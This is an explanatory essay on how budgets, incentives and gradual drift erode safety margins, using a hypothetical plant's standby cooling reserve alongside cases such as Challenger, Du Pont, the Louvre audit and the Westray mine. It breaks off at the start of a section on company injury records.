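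A record can also stay clean because somebody changes the definition of failure. Cracks kept appearing in the turbine blades of the shuttle's main engines. The US Federal Aviation Administration counted a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a blade that had broken completely. Feynman observed that no engine had yet failed by that definition. He allowed that it might be reasonable, since inspectors could replace cracked blades between flights and three engines had run for a long time with cracked blades that didn't break. But a director who heard only that no engine had ever failed would not know that blades were cracking or that the definition had changed.

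### When a clean record is strong evidence

If an airline fleet makes three million flights without a particular kind of accident, the rule of three puts the rate below one in a million per flight. That is good evidence that such accidents are rare. The plant has the same kind of record, but it adds only one trial a year, while the fleet adds thousands a day.

Another advantage of flights is that the airline can measure how close each one came to trouble. When an airliner lands with its 45 minutes of reserve fuel untouched, the airline learns more than that it did not crash. After a million landings, an analyst can plot how often crews used five minutes of the reserve, or twenty, or forty. If almost nobody used more than ten, there would be a serious case for carrying less. This method suits the plant's standby cooling system poorly, because that system is either needed or not.

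A large number of past launches helps in estimating risk only if those launches are comparable to the ones being planned. The Air Force's range safety officer had estimated the reliability of solid-fuel rockets from all previous launches. Of nearly 2,900, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25, though Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, which is a legitimate kind of objection because people may build a crewed rocket with more care. Even allowing for such care, Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 was probably unachievable. He also noticed that the officials who rejected the historical record then relied on their own much shorter one.

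The system also has to stay the same for its record to predict future failures. The shuttle's main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. Engineers were finding and fixing faults, so the early record made the engines look worse than they had become. A record can also make a system look safer than it will be. Most flights had run the engines at 104% of their rated power, but NASA planned to use 109% for heavier payloads, and blades were thought to crack in about half the time at that level. Clean flights at 104% were therefore weaker evidence about the safety of flights at 109%. Removing the plant's reserve is a similar but much larger change.

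Finally, the trials must be independent. If the main cooling is only likely to fail in an extreme heatwave, and the region has had two of those in twenty years, then the record contains two trials that matter, though a director might count all 7,300 or so days as safe trials. Two clean trials rule out only failure rates above 78% per heatwave. Similarly, fifty plants that all bought the same valve from the same supplier may have clean records for years and then start to fail together.

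The limits of clean records are extreme in safety-critical software. Around 1990, some systems had to have a probability of failure below one in a billion per hour, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. By the rule of three, demonstrating this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would still need 340 years, and a change to the program could make the earlier hours irrelevant. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) drew attention to this gap between what customers demanded and what anyone could show. The problem remains, and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recognises how difficult such demonstrations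 are.

As a rule of thumb, someone who starts out treating every failure rate as equally plausible and then sees a clean record should give roughly even odds that the next period of the same length will also be clean. Twenty clean years at the plant would justify about a 51% chance of another twenty, whereas the engineers' estimate of a 2% chance of failure a year implies 67%. So a director who dismisses that estimate as gloomy and relies on the record alone should be more worried about the plant than the engineers are.

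The engineers can use records of individual parts, which fail more often than whole plants do, as well as the plant's accident record. Twenty years of monthly tests make 240 attempts to start the standby system. If every one succeeded, the chance of a failed start is probably below 1.25%. Other companies' records for the same pumps and valves may contain many thousands of trials. An estimate that combines such figures can still miss a cause that nobody thought of or one that disables several parts at once. But a director who doubts the 2% can ask which component records it rests on and check them this month, instead of waiting 152 years for enough evidence from the plant's accident record.

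## How budgets reward what can be measured

Suppose the plant's manager has checked the component records, accepts the engineers' 2%, and does not underweight rare events as the students in the laboratory did. The manager may still drop the reserve, because the people who gain from the cut are mostly not those who would bear the losses from an accident.

### A five-year term

A manager who drops the reserve and then runs the plant for five years saves $10 million. The chance of finishing those five years without a serious accident is 0.98^5, or 90%, compared with 98% if the reserve had stayed. So nine in ten managers who make this cut will leave with the saving on their record and no serious accident. Over the same five years, the cut adds about $30 million in expected accident losses.

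Suppose the saving earns the manager bonuses of $50,000 a year, or $250,000 over the term. The cut raises the chance of an accident during those years by 7.1 percentage points. Purely as a bet, it pays unless an accident would cost the manager more than $3.5 million. Losing a job and a reputation might cost that much early in a well-paid career, but not two years before retirement. (Managers also have consciences, and many of them work within range of the explosion.)

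Short terms, which people often blame for such decisions, encourage them when the credit arrives before the danger. A short term doesn't do this by itself, because every year in the job brings both a saving and a risk. Suppose the manager saves the same money by skipping maintenance, and the yearly risk of an accident stays at 0.5% for two years before wear raises it to 2%. The chance of a five-year term without an accident is then 93%, and an accident would have to cost the manager about $5.8 million to outweigh the same bonuses.

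The company could also make the manager share the losses. A manager who received 1% of the savings and paid 1% of any accident loss would expect to gain $100,000 over the term and lose about $285,000, so would keep the reserve. But 1% of a $400 million loss is $4 million, which few plant managers could pay. In practice, a company can only withhold a bonus or fire the manager who made the cut, and that manager may have left by the time of the accident. If nobody restores the reserve, there is a 90% chance that the first accident happens in a later manager's term.

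### Losses outside the company

The $400 million includes everyone's losses. Suppose the company could pay only $100 million of that before going bankrupt, and workers, neighbours and taxpayers would bear the rest. The reserve then saves the company $1.5 million a year (1.5% of $100 million) but costs it $2 million.

| Whose money | Gain per year from the cut | Expected loss per year from the cut |
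|---|---|---|
| Everybody's | $2 million | $6 million |
| The company's, if it bears $100 million of an accident | $2 million | $1.5 million |
| The manager's, if an accident would cost the manager $1 million | $50,000 | $15,000 |

Even an owner who planned to keep the plant forever and did the arithmetic perfectly would make this cut. The reserve is worth buying for the company only if the company would bear at least a third of the total loss. Uncertainty and poor feedback, which are Reason's explanations, do not cause this cut, and a better risk report would not prevent it. Laws that make companies pay for the damage they cause would help, but only up to the amount the company can afford. Beyond that, somebody has to require the reserve or make the company insure against the full loss.

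### Two tasks, one of them measured

Bonuses can also draw effort away from protection, even when nobody has proposed a cut. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models how this happens. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which no test measured.

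At the plant, the manager divides working time between output, which gets *t*₁ hours, and protection, which gets *t*₂. The company can't observe the hours, so it relies on two measures:

*x*₁ = *t*₁ + noise

*x*₂ = *t*₂ + noise

pay = *b* + *a*₁*x*₁ + *a*₂*x*₂

Here *b* is a fixed salary, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the rewards for each unit of measured output and measured protection. The noise in *x*₁ is small, because the flow meter is accurate. If *x*₂ is the accident record, almost all of its variation is noise.

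In the simplest version, an hour of work is equally tiring on either task. An extra hour on output earns the manager *a*₁ on average, and an extra hour on protection earns *a*₂. If *a*₁ is larger, the manager gains from every hour moved from protection to output, so protection gets no time. Both tasks get time only if *a*₁ = *a*₂.

The obvious remedy is to raise *a*₂. But *x*₂ mostly reflects luck, so a large *a*₂ turns the manager's pay into a lottery. A manager who dislikes risk will want compensation for that, which in the model comes to

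½ × *r* × *a*₂² × σ²

where *r* is the strength of the dislike and σ² is the variance of the noise. As the measure gets noisier this cost grows without limit, so the company has to shrink *a*₂ towards zero. The two rewards must be equal for protection to get any time, so *a*₁ has to shrink with it. If the company needs some of both tasks, it ends up paying a fixed salary, although it can measure output perfectly well.

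A fixed salary gives the manager no financial reason to work. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are content to work up to a certain number of hours and don't mind which task they spend them on, and so will follow instructions. On this assumption, they prove that a fixed wage is best whenever the measured task is worthless without the unmeasured one. They think this explains why home renovation contracts seldom reward the builder for finishing on time, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. Commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so rewarding speed does less harm.

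Usually the two tasks compete less completely. Let *V*₁ be what an extra hour on output is worth to the company, *V*₂ what an extra hour on protection is worth, and *s* the hours of protection that the manager drops for each extra hour on output. If nobody can measure protection, the best reward for output is

*a*₁ = (*V*₁ − *s* × *V*₂) / (1 + an allowance for risk)

The numerator is the value of an hour of output minus the value of the protection it displaces. Suppose an hour on output is worth $200, an hour on protection is worth $600, and each extra hour on output displaces 15 minutes of protection. Leaving the risk allowance aside, the company should reward output as if it were worth $50 an hour. If each extra hour displaces half an hour of protection, the value falls to minus $100, and the company shouldn't reward output at all. When the tasks help each other, *s* is negative, and the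 reward should be stronger than if output were the only task.

The model is about time and attention, but a manager dividing a budget faces much the same choice. The model also counts against a simple version of Reason's claim. Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why so many employees get a fixed wage, and they argue that employers already understand the danger. Production wins in this way only if the company rewards output too strongly, or if the reward comes from outside the company's control, such as from rival firms that hire managers based on their output figures.

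Companies can also put well-measured tasks in one job with strong rewards and badly measured tasks in another with a fixed salary, which is one argument for a separate safety department. This keeps production work from taking the inspector's time, but someone higher up still divides the money between the departments. Companies can instead let the person who runs the business own it. At the time of the paper, McDonald's and Burger King franchise holders kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. It was safe to give franchise holders strong rewards because they would also suffer if the restaurant ran down. A plant's owner would have the same reason to look after the plant, but not to protect the neighbours.

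Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from restaurants, sales forces and building work, which supports the general logic but has little bearing on accidents. Studies of companies' finances and injury records test the claim about safety more directly.

### How firefighting crowds out prevention

The model describes a single choice. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*, followed what happens over months and years, using more than a dozen case studies in industries that included chemicals, oil, cars and semiconductors. They were studying programs to improve quality and maintenance, most of which failed, and found the same loop in almost every organization:

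1. Output falls short of its target, and managers press people to work harder.
2. People put in overtime and take fewer breaks. When they run out of hours, they skip maintenance and training.
3. Output rises at once, because a machine that nobody has stopped for maintenance is still running.
4. Months later, worn machines start to break down, and mechanics leave planned maintenance to do repairs.
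5. Output falls short again, by more than before, and the pressure increases.

Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. It is hard to notice from inside because step 3 looks like success. In their example, a team needs another six hours of productive work per person each week. Under pressure, people find two hours by wasting less time and four by skipping maintenance and training. The manager sees all six hours, concludes that people had been slacking, and overestimates the benefit of the pressure by a factor of three. When breakdowns increase, the manager is likely to blame lazy workers again.

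The trap also affects who gets promoted. In a company with frequent crises, the people who rescue late projects and restart broken production lines get noticed. One project leader told Repenning and Sterman that he had risen this way. An engineer at a car company gave them the quote they used as their title. Over time, people who are good in a crisis fill the senior posts, and they tend to promote others like themselves. At the plant, a manager who kept the standby cooling system in perfect order for five years would have little to talk about at a promotion interview.

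In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it was spending 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, while its plants were running 10–15% less of the time. Years of cost-cutting had removed planned maintenance and left expensive emergency repairs. A team built a computer model of the problem and turned it into a game that showed mechanics and managers the effects of several years of neglect in an afternoon. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that adopted the program by the end of 1993, and rose by an average of 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not.

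BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, began using the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, as managers had learned to expect from the game. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents and lost hours fell by a factor of four. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 stopping the refinery from burning off butane, and saved it $1.5 million a year. Members of the team had known how to do this for eight years but believed they had no time or resources for improvements.

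These success stories come partly from people who worked on the programs. Plants were not assigned to the programs at random, and those that volunteered may have had better managers to begin with. Still, the butane case is hard to explain if companies already make every investment that pays for itself.

The cases also suggest that the plant's reserve would be hard to sustain. Managers neglected pumps, even though a pump that fails once a year gives them far better feedback than a standby system that prevents an accident once in 67 years. Lima recovered because the extra maintenance produced visible results within a few years, which the reserve almost certainly would not. At Du Pont, corporate cost-cutting took people away from the program and limited its spread despite its visible success.

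### Who has to prove what

In budget meetings, one person often proposes a change, another objects, and the result depends on which of them has to prove their case. People rarely compare the full expected cost of both options.

At the plant, the reserve pays for itself only if the hazard rate without it would be above 1%. The meeting's chair could ask the engineers to show that the cut is dangerous, or ask the director to show that it is safe.

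- To show danger from accident records alone, the engineers must rule out a rate of 1% or less. One accident in twenty years at an identical plant without a reserve wouldn't be enough, because a plant with a 1% rate has an 18% chance of at least one. By the usual 5% convention, they would need two accidents.
- To show safety from records alone, the director must rule out a rate of 1% or more. By the rule of three, that takes about 300 clean years without the reserve.

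Neither side can prove its case, so the side that has to will lose. The chair decides the outcome, perhaps without noticing, by choosing which side to ask for proof.

On the evening before *Challenger*'s last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, advised against flying in the cold, and NASA managers disputed their evidence. Thiokol staff later told the presidential commission that they normally had to show that a launch was safe, but this time they felt they had to prove it was unsafe. They couldn't prove it because they had data from very few cold launches, and Thiokol's management withdrew the objection.

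The burden of proof should depend on the relative harm of cutting a useful reserve and keeping a useless one. The reserve is worth its price if the engineers have at least a one-in-three chance of being right, so the director should have to show a two-in-three chance that it does nothing. This standard is demanding, but a director with good component data could meet it. If the burden always fell on whoever wants to cut, nobody could ever remove anything, and the plant would be stuck with a second reserve that at best breaks even.

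The burden also depends on how a company draws up its budget. If each year's budget starts from last year's, the reserve stays unless somebody proposes cutting it. Under zero-based budgeting, departments must justify all their spending afresh each year, so the engineers have to win the argument every time. If they have a 90% chance of winning each year, the reserve has only a 35% chance of lasting ten years. Zero-based budgeting is good at finding spending that is no longer needed, so a company may want to use it for travel and consultants but exempt standby cooling.

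### What voters reward

Elected governments face a version of the manager's problem. Voters decide whether to keep them in office and can see a relief cheque after a flood more easily than a flood that a levee prevented.

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether this affects elections. They combined presidential results for US counties from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending on relief and preparedness. Relief included payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness included flood control and earthquake planning. Their regression compared each county with itself in other election years and adjusted for national swings, so a county's usual politics and a president's general popularity should not distort the result.

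When disaster relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, and each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect on votes. The estimated effect was slightly negative, and its margin of error rules out a gain larger than about a sixth of the gain from relief. Federal spending followed the same pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year for relief and $195 million for preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

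Preparedness nevertheless seems to have been an excellent investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. One percent of the spending was about $6.7 million, and 0.105% of the damage was about $49.4 million, so each dollar prevented about $7.37 of damage in one cycle. They estimated that each dollar prevented about $15 of damage when later years were included, assuming a 4% interest rate and defences that wear out at 6% a year.

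These figures are rough. The statistical margin of error alone puts the return in one cycle between about $1.60 and $13 per dollar spent, though even the low end exceeds the cost. The figures are also averages. Healy and Malhotra point out that if governments fund the most urgent projects first, the next dollar will prevent less damage than the last one did.

It is less clear why voters behaved this way. Simple short-sightedness is a poor explanation, because relief in the final year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years. Relief won votes when it was paid to individuals, but not when it went to communities, for example to clear debris. Almost all preparedness money went to communities and only 0.4% to individuals, so voters may have been rewarding personal payments rather than favoring relief over preparedness, and the data can't separate these explanations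 well.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to prioritize prevention over relief and only 20% wanted the reverse. Most kept that preference after reading arguments for the other side. Survey respondents don't have to pay for what they support, but Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures to fund disaster prevention passed about as often as other ballot measures. They suggest that voters would reward prevention if they heard about it, and cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief.

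The two findings are compatible, because voters decide on prevention directly in a ballot measure, but in a presidential election they have to remember who paid for a levee. If Gilens and colleagues are right, the problem is mostly a lack of feedback, and politicians could reduce it by publicizing their work. A little evidence suggests this can succeed. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran Project Impact, which gave selected communities up to $1 million each and deliberately involved local businesses and leaders. Healy and Malhotra found that the governing Democrats did 1.9% better between 1996 and 2000 in those counties than elsewhere, though other differences between the counties could explain this. The Bush administration cancelled the program in February 2001, on the day of an earthquake near Seattle. People there credited the program with limiting the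 damage.

### Mitigation grants and the Louvre

FEMA's more recent grants for disaster prevention had a similar fate, at least for a while. In April 2025 the agency ended Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), a program created during President Trump's first term, and cancelled its awards from 2020 to 2023. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* reports that FEMA called the program "politicized" and an example of "waste, fraud and abuse". A coalition of states sued. Bloomberg Government's *FEMA’s Gutting of Disaster Mitigation Program Ruled Unlawful* reports that the states cited a study which found that each dollar of such spending avoids roughly $6 in costs. In December 2025 a federal judge ruled for the states, finding among other things that FEMA had unlawfully redirected the money to disaster relief.

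In March 2026, after the states returned to court to enforce the ruling, FEMA offered up to $1 billion under the same program (Bloomberg Government, *FEMA to Offer $1 Billion for Disaster Resilience After Lawsuit*, 2026). The agency's announcement did not mention the court. Officials said that they had completed an evaluation, that the program had become too focused on climate change under President Biden, and that they would now run it with "good stewardship of taxpayer money" (Dance, *FEMA to Relaunch Climate Resiliency Grants, Complying With Court Order*, 2026).

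Money moved from prevention to relief, as one would expect from Healy and Malhotra's results, but the officials gave other reasons and may have been sincere. An average return of $6 doesn't show that every cancelled grant was worthwhile. The case is better evidence about how to protect prevention spending. Congress had required FEMA to set aside a minimum amount for it each year, which gave the states a requirement to enforce.

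A fixed budget rule can also protect visible spending rather than safety. The Louvre's founding decree reserves 20% of its ticket revenue for buying works of art. France's audit court, the Cour des comptes, reported in *L’établissement public du musée du Louvre* (2025) that the museum had committed €105.4 million of its own money to acquisitions between 2018 and 2024, and €63.5 million to refitting galleries. Over the same period, it spent €26.7 million on maintaining the building and bringing it up to standard, and €59.5 million on restoring the historic palace. Fewer than one in four of the new works were on display. The auditors concluded that the museum had favoured "visible and attractive" projects over upkeep, including work on safety and security equipment.

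The museum's performance contract with the culture ministry fits the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. The contract lists the indicators that the ministry will track. A 2022 change added an indicator for the creation of a new department of Byzantine art and dropped the only one that tracked the museum's plans for its technical equipment. In the winter of 2023–24, technical failures forced two exhibitions to close early.

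On 19 October 2025, thieves used a truck-mounted lift to reach a window at the Louvre and stole crown jewels worth $102 million. Auditors had reviewed the museum before the theft, according to the Associated Press' *The Louvre urged to speed up security upgrades in audit* (2025). Their criticism is more useful than most findings of neglect because they were not looking for the causes of a known disaster, but it doesn't prove that a larger maintenance budget would have stopped the thieves.

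The museum's managers had already partly changed course. In 2024 they began work on a renovation plan with the ministry's support, whose first two phases are estimated to cost €481 million over ten years. They had also launched a project to build a new entrance and a separate room for the *Mona Lisa*, now estimated at €667 million, without first doing a feasibility study. The auditors want the museum to put the technical work first and to abolish the 20% rule. La Tribune de l’Art's *Acquisitions, collateral victims of the Cour des comptes report (and the Louvre’s)* blames poor management instead, and argues that the museum should buy better rather than spend less. With better management, the museum might well have repaired the building without touching the art budget, since it also had €130 million in the bank from licensing its name to a museum in Abu Dhabi.

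## How small cuts add up to drift

*Drift* is the gradual loss of safety margin through many small decisions, each reasonable to those who made it. A plant can lose the reserve its standby cooling system provides without anybody proposing to drop the system. One manager ends weekend cover for the crew, the next delays replacing a worn pump, and a third replaces the monthly test with a quarterly one. A director who wants to drop the whole system, by contrast, has to propose it at a meeting, where the engineers can object.

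### Rasmussen's three boundaries

The best-known model of drift comes from *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) by Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk. He pictured an organization's way of working as a point moving in a space with three boundaries. An organization that crosses the boundary of economic failure loses so much money that it closes. If it crosses the boundary of unacceptable workload, the job is more than the staff can or will do. If it crosses the boundary of safe performance, it may have an accident.

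The point keeps moving because people keep trying slightly different ways of doing their jobs. Rasmussen compared these variations to the jostling of molecules in a gas. Two steady pressures give the movement a direction. Managers push for lower costs, which moves the point away from economic failure, and workers look for easier ways to do the job, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures also move it towards the safety boundary, so the organization will probably drift towards that boundary without anyone intending it.

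People can usually tell when they are getting close to the other two boundaries. The finance director sees losses grow, and an overworked crew complains. People get much less warning near the safety boundary. The teaching guide *Rasmussen and practical drift* explains that accidents are rare and usually come from unexpected combinations of events, so operators have little evidence of where the boundary lies. It can also move, such as when a company adopts new technology. People may find it only by crossing it, and by then it may be too late to go back.

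The migration is usually slow, but it can speed up suddenly. *Going Solid* (2005), by Rasmussen and the safety researcher Richard Cook, applies the model to patient safety and describes what happens when an organization abruptly runs out of the slack it needs to handle surprises. A ward with three empty beds can cope with an unexpected admission, but once the beds are full, every new patient disrupts care elsewhere.

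### How layered defences hide decay

Hazardous plants usually have several layers of protection, so that no single failure causes an accident. But Rasmussen noted that if one layer stops working, people may not notice the loss because the others still hold. What one department can safely do then depends on what other departments have done to their own layers.

Say a plant has two independent layers of protection, each of which fails 1 time in 100 when needed. Both fail together 1 time in 10,000. Two departments, each responsible for one layer, save money by letting their layers decline until each fails 1 time in 10. Each department assumes the other layer is as good as ever, so it expects the combined figure to worsen to 1 in 1,000, but because both layers have declined, the figure worsens to 1 in 100.

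Rasmussen traced a similar pattern in the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had made the ship less stable. Separately, managers had put the crew under time pressure and transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where it had to dock differently. People in several parts of the business were each trying to keep costs down, and none could easily see in their daily work how their decisions combined.

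A backup can also discourage people from checking the thing it backs up. Marais and Leveson's *Archetypes for Organisational Safety* describes an Air Force system with two relief valves, the second in case the first failed. An operator commanded the first valve to open and, when its indicator lights came on, left the second shut. But the lights showed only that power had reached the first valve. It had not opened, and the system exploded. The engineers had been so confident in the backup that they saw no need to examine the wiring.

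Safety equipment can deteriorate even as it looks better cared for at each inspection. Reason describes how the Royal Navy of the 1860s to 1880s, with no major war to fight and fewer sails to mend, kept its sailors busy polishing. Captains won promotion for gleaming ships. Crews took the heavy watertight doors off their hinges and filed and rubbed them until they shone but were no longer watertight.

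Insurers and regulators are also layers of protection, and they too face commercial pressure. In Rasmussen's analysis of shipping accidents, competition brought on by the depressed market of the 1980s neutralized insurers and national authorities as checks on shipowners.

### The unrocked boat

Reason credits the phrase "the unrocked boat" to a 1992 work by Constance Perin, who used it to describe how safeguards gradually eroded in the largely accident-free years before the Clapham Junction rail crash in London. Reason thought the phrase applied equally well to many other disasters, including the *Challenger* launch and the collapse of Barings Bank.

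In the 1997 book *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*, Reason drew the pattern as a diagram with production on one axis and protection on the other. A company ends in bankruptcy if it has far more protection than its production can pay for, and in catastrophe if it has far too little for what it produces. The diagram traces the history of an imaginary organization between these extremes. An accident frightens its managers into adding protection, but during the quiet period that follows, protection wears away while production grows, until there is another accident. On such a diagram, a company can drift toward catastrophe without cutting anything, by increasing production while protection stays the same.

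NASA went through the quiet part of this cycle before the *Challenger* accident. Marais and Leveson write that NASA built one of the best safety programs of its time after a launch-pad fire in 1967. After declaring the shuttle operational, it reduced or reorganized several of its safety and quality offices. The presidential commission concluded that NASA had apparently expected "routine" flights to need less work from these offices.

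Accidents push organizations back towards safety, but Brooker's *The Operations Gradient*, a software engineer's essay on Rasmussen's model, gives three reasons they are a poor way to correct drift. They provide no information in the years between them, memories of them fade, and investigators may draw the wrong lesson. For example, an investigation that blames the operator may leave the eroded margin unrepaired.

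### Twenty years of trimming

An accident record would reveal little of this, as the plant from the earlier sections shows. The plant starts with the full reserve and a hazard rate of 0.5%. After every five years without an accident, management trims the reserve. Each trim multiplies the hazard rate by the square root of 2 (about 1.4), so two trims double it. After the fourth trim, at the end of year 20, the reserve is gone and the hazard rate is 2%.

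| Years | Hazard rate | Expected accident loss per year | Chance of a clean record up to the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0.5% | $2.0 million | 98% |
| 6–10 | 0.7% | $2.8 million | 94% |
| 11–15 | 1.0% | $4.0 million | 90% |
| 16–20 | 1.4% | $5.7 million | 83% |
| 21 onwards | 2.0% | $8.0 million | |

The plant has an 83% chance of running for all twenty years without a serious accident. So in five out of six such plants, managers would see the clean record grow from five years to twenty while the risk quadrupled. If they had never cut the reserve, the chance of the same record would have been only a little higher, at 90%.

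If each trim saves $500,000 a year, the first one is a mistake, because it adds about $830,000 a year in expected accident losses. But it is an easy mistake to make. The trim would have broken even if it had multiplied the hazard rate by 1.25 instead of 1.4, and few engineers could estimate the effect of a staffing change that precisely. The fourth trim saves the same amount but adds $2.3 million a year in expected losses, because it multiplies a rate that is already much higher. It would have to raise the hazard rate by less than 9% to break even.

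Each trim should therefore need better evidence than the one before. In practice, each is likely to need less, because managers can point to a longer clean record. They will also tend to compare each proposal with the current plant. They can therefore approve each step, such as the third trim's rise from 1% to 1.4%, without anyone ever approving the full rise from 0.5% to 2%.

By the end of year 20, the trims have saved $15 million and added about $32 million in expected accident losses.

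### A simulated mine

The trimming example assumes that managers keep cutting until an accident happens. A simulation can instead let their behaviour respond to events. *A System Dynamics Analysis of the Westray Mine Disaster* (Cooke, 2001) simulates a coal mine in Nova Scotia where an explosion killed 26 miners in May 1992, about a year after the mine opened. The mine's contract required a power company to pay for its coal, up to a fixed amount, whether or not the company needed it, but only if the mine could deliver.

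Cooke's model follows the mine week by week. Its main variables are the backlog of orders, the mine's capacity, the number of miners and their experience, the rate of incidents such as roof falls, and how committed managers and miners are to safety. Two feedback loops matter most:

- Incidents reduce the mine's capacity, so the backlog grows. Managers push harder for coal and care less about safety, and there are more incidents.
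- When incidents become frequent enough, managers pay more attention to safety. When incidents become rare, they turn to other things. Cooke identifies this loop with the unrocked boat.

With no incidents, the simulated mine ran steadily. Cooke then added one incident a week, each reducing capacity by 1%. Managers' commitment to safety fell and incidents increased, peaking after about 100 weeks. Managers then reacted, the incident rate fell, and their commitment weakened again. The cycles continued for years, although nothing outside the mine had changed.

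When four incidents a week each cut capacity by 5%, the incident rate grew exponentially. The mine lost two-thirds of its capacity within a year. Managers hired inexperienced miners to make up the lost output, which put more people underground as the danger rose.

Cooke then kept these heavy losses in the simulation but almost removed the effect of production pressure on managers' commitment to safety. The incident rate stayed under control, but capacity still collapsed. Cooke thought such a mine would probably have closed for lack of money but could have operated safely until then.

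In a test of the model that started with a single miner, the mine did worse with no incidents than with one every ten weeks. Without incidents, managers saw little reason to train anyone, and the mine ended up hiring 85 miners. With occasional incidents, managers provided training and the mine needed only 69.

These results depend on Cooke's assumptions, and Cooke acknowledges that many of them had not been tested empirically. The model leaves out the mine's geology, which may have made an explosion hard to prevent. Cooke also built the model from the public inquiry's findings, so its ability to reproduce the disaster is weak evidence that it is right. The model does show that the same mine can stabilize, go through cycles or run out of control, depending on how strongly production pressure affects safety.

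Major roof falls happened regularly at Westray, workers complained, and some experienced miners left. Managers had plenty of warning and still put production first, so better information alone would probably not have stopped them.

### The hindsight objection

Rasmussen's evidence for migration towards the safety boundary included court reports on Zeebrugge, Chernobyl and the chemical disasters at Bhopal and Flixborough. After an explosion, an investigator will almost always find skipped checks and reduced budgets. *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who objects that as many departures from procedure may come before safe outcomes as before accidents.

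Rasmussen's own observations partly support Dekker. Workers almost never follow rules exactly, and civil servants sometimes strike by following every rule. It is therefore easy to find someone who broke a rule after an accident. Another researcher, Erik Hollnagel, argues that people's adjustments are normally a "drift to success", in which they gradually learn to handle uncertainty. At the plant, the crew might have found a faster way to start the standby system, which would partly make up for the lost staff.

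The trimming example shows how accident reports could mislead. Imagine 100 plants that trim their reserves as in the table and 100 that never do. After twenty years, about 17 of the plants that trimmed and 10 of the others will have had an accident. Of the 27 accident reports, 17, or 63%, will include a history of trimming. That is only modestly above the 50% of all plants that trimmed, even though trimming quadrupled the hazard rate by the end. If every plant in the industry had trimmed, every report would include trimming, even if trimming were harmless. To tell whether trimming is harmful, someone has to study the 173 plants that had no accident.

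The objection shows only that disaster reports cannot settle how common or harmful drift is. The theory also risks becoming impossible to refute, because someone can say of any safe organization that it is drifting and has not had its accident yet.

### Detecting drift in advance

One precaution is to start with a larger margin, so that more of it can erode before an accident happens. Rasmussen expected people to adapt by using up the extra margin. He thought that working near a known boundary may be safer than keeping an excessive margin that erodes unpredictably. Brooker is less sure that people adapt so fully, because road travel has become much safer since researchers first made this argument, and skiers do not seem to take significantly more risks when they wear helmets. Even if people use up only part of a margin, somebody still has to measure how much is left.

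Rasmussen wrote that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel." The plant's accident log is a poor channel, but the state of the standby system is easy to measure. Suppose that each trim leaves the system without a crew, or waiting for repairs, for more of the year, and that the original 0.5% comes entirely from accidents the system could not have stopped. The plant then runs at the full 2% rate on any day the system is out of action. The hazard rates in the table correspond to about 50 days a year out of action after the first trim, 122 after the second, 222 after the third and all 365 after the fourth. A manager who counted these days would notice the first trim within a year.

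Rasmussen proposed something similar for whole plants. Before a nuclear or chemical plant opens, its engineers have to show that the predicted risk is acceptable. Their prediction relies on assumptions, such as that the crew will test a certain pump every month. Rasmussen wanted companies to treat these assumptions as requirements and keep checking them against operating data, which he called a "live" risk analysis.

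Managers should compare the results with the plant's original design, because a comparison with last year would hide a slow decline. Marais and Leveson recommend tying safety goals to outside standards, which makes the goals harder to lower quietly. They also warn about postponing deadlines, which lowers a goal without changing its wording.

Overdue repairs, disabled alarms and failed tests are useful signs too. Reported near misses are harder to interpret, because their number depends on how willing people are to report them. When the US Federal Aviation Administration gave pilots who reported near-collisions protection from prosecution, reports tripled. When it withdrew the protection, reports fell to about a sixth. A company that rewards the team with the fewest reported incidents may likewise get fewer reports without having fewer incidents. Brooker suggests involving operators directly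 in decisions about how hard to run a system, since they can sense trouble continuously, not only after accidents.

Drift is hard to detect in software, even though companies can collect operating data automatically. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, argues that common anomaly-detection methods can confuse safe trade-offs with a build-up of risk. Engineers also change the software so often that a monitoring model may be out of date before the rare failure it should predict occurs.

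Measurements like these could also answer the hindsight objection. A company with fifty similar plants could define drift now, record it at every plant, and check later whether the plants that drifted most had more failed tests and near misses. Those events are much more common than explosions, so the company could learn something within a few years. The data would also include the plants that made cuts and stayed safe.

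## What company records show

Economists have run a rougher version of that test by matching companies' finances to their accident and injury records. Hardly any of these records include safety budgets, so researchers usually have to infer safety spending from how many people are hurt.

### Financial pressure and injuries

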